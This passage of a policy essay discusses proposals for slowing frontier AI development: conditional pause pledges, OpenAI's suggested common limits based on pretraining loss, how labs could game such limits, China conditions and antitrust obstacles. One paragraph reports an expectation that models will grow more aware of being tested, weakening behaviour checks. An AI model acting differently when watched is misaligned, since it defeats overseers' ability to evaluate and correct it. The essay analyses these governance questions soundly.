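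This assumes that stopping would delay the catastrophe rather than let someone more reckless cause it, and the two men disagree about that. But the replaceability argument is no reason for Anthropic to cap its promise at 14 days whatever its rivals do. A lab in its position could publish a schedule that commits it to wait 14 days while it acts alone, and 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google bind themselves to 60. Anthropic would wait the extra time only if they accepted, so it would not lose ground to them by doing so.

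### OpenAI's limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI proposes that labs stop at an agreed level of capability until they have made enough progress on safety. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests measuring capability partly by pretraining loss.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, in a huge amount of text. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero, and a worse one has a higher loss. Pretraining loss is the average over many tokens that the model has not seen before:

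- loss = average of −ln p
- perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (perplexity about 2.7). Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76 (perplexity 2.1). Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (perplexity about 2), but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, which would make current methods of checking their behaviour less effective.

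He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This proposal is more specific than the September statements because it includes conditions for both stopping and resuming. It doesn't yet include a number for the limit, and no other lab is obliged to follow it.

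Comparing labs is difficult, as Pachocki acknowledged. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two labs' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one lab divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,800 tokens, its loss per token is 0.65, and it seems to have passed Pachocki's danger zone even though its model is no better. The labs could avoid this by comparing total loss on the same text, but they would need a text that none of them had trained on, perhaps one that an outside evaluator kept secret.

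A lab can also make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In Anthropic's reply to the proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea and publishes the company's own loss figures, but notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Under a limit on loss alone, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. They could also use the time to find better training methods, then jump ahead when the limit ended.

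Labs could also cheat on a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its high loss would make it look safe. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and that it could form part of a better system.

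Limits on computing power also have a gap, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who prefers loss to computing power alone for that reason. An agreement would do better to use both measures, because a lab that met a limit on only one could still speed up by improving whatever the other measured.

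### The condition that China join

On 6 December Amodei said that the American industry should not pause unless China joined a global pause. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of this "very low" but added "but we should try". He thought a more realistic option was a global slowdown in which democracies would adopt controls, including security and export measures that also held China back, and China would limit its own development because powerful AI threatens the Communist Party.

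The length of the American lead justifies this condition for a long pause, but not for one of a few weeks.

Amodei's condition is also weaker than a conditional commitment. He says America should pause *only if* China does, which means America should carry on if China doesn't. He doesn't promise that America, or even Anthropic, will pause *if* China does. He can't make that promise for the country, but he could make it for his company. Since he thinks China will probably refuse, Anthropic probably wouldn't have to pause. The promise would also give American officials something to use in talks with China.

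By early December 2026, the main measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay while it is ahead | In force since February | Anthropic having a lead |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Under way | Anthropic's decision |
| Anthropic's delay of its next training run | Until January at the earliest | Anthropic's view of its own progress on safety |
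| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted as an experiment | Anthropic's decision |
| 60- to 90-day wait for all frontier labs | Proposed | A new law |
| Common limits based on pretraining loss | Proposed | Labs agreeing on the measure, the number and the milestone |
| Common limits in democracies | Proposed | Other labs and governments |
| Pause in the United States | Opposed by Amodei unless global | China |

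Each commitment in force was made by a single company, which can reverse it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Any plan that depends on other labs joining is still a proposal. No one in the table has promised to take a stated step once named rivals have signed up to it, so the 2026 pledges don't show whether an assurance contract among labs would work.

### Signing first or stopping first

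Geoffrey Irving argues that conditional promises are not always easier to obtain than unconditional ones, even though a conditional promise commits a lab to less. A company that decides to pause on its own can do so on terms that suit it, but one that has promised to pause if others do must first decide whether they have. It has to rely on ambiguous evidence from rivals who have their own reasons for what they say, and Irving argues that companies tend not to act on evidence of that kind.

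The Altman and Brockman statement shows why it is hard to judge whether the condition in such a promise has been met. If Anthropic had promised to stop training once OpenAI did, it would have had to decide whether a pause on "top models" counted, whether OpenAI had kept to it, and whether it would last. With so much at stake, Anthropic could easily have found a reason to conclude that OpenAI had not met the condition.

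An assurance contract removes some of the ambiguity, since anyone can count signatures. Evaluators could remove more by certifying that a lab had kept its promise, so that its rivals didn't have to judge for themselves. But the labs would have to trust the evaluators, and someone would still have to interpret the terms.

Irving's own plan is for one lab to stop and then resume if nobody follows. That lab also has to interpret ambiguous evidence, but while it is in doubt it stays stopped, at least until it loses patience, whereas a lab that has only promised to stop once others do carries on.

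The AI Futures Project wants the United States to stop first too. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

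One objection is that China would have less reason to make concessions if America had already paused, and could draw out the talks while it caught up. Lifland would presumably answer that America could resume development, so China would still have something to gain from a deal. That threat is believable only while America still has some lead, so a pause made as an opening offer needs a deadline, even if the negotiators keep it secret.

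The case for going first is that promises alone are unconvincing. Chinese officials who hear American executives call for a slowdown while releasing new models may reasonably suspect a trick. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody in China was having the same change of heart. A pause that visibly cost American companies money would be harder to dismiss. If it convinced China that America would keep to an agreement, it could make slowing down China's best choice in an assurance game. It would not persuade a government that preferred to race whatever America did.

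### Competition law

Labs that want a joint agreement may also need permission. American antitrust law restricts agreements in which competitors limit their output, and a contract to hold back new models could look like one, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

A company is generally freer to set its own limits than to agree on them with rivals. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that each lab could use loss on its own and adopt the common limits for itself. That may be legally safer than a signed contract, though companies that announce matching limits after discussing them might still attract a regulator's attention. Separate commitments are also less reassuring to a lab that wants to know its rivals are bound before it slows down.

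A law requiring every lab to wait 60 days would avoid the antitrust problem, because the labs would be obeying the government and not an agreement with each other. It would also cover labs that would never have signed an agreement, and it could include penalties for labs that cheated. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from antitrust law and leave the labs to settle the terms. Either change would take time, and politicians who share Sacks's suspicions might see it as a favour to the leading companies.

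The law is probably not the only obstacle. In a letter, Shaya Zarkesh blamed Anthropic's distrust of its competitors for holding back cooperation, and a legal exemption would not remove that distrust. But a lab that says the law prevents an agreement can still publicly ask the government for permission to make one. It could name the rivals it needs, the limit it would accept and the evaluators it would trust. If the government gave permission, the lab would have to sign or give a different reason for refusing.
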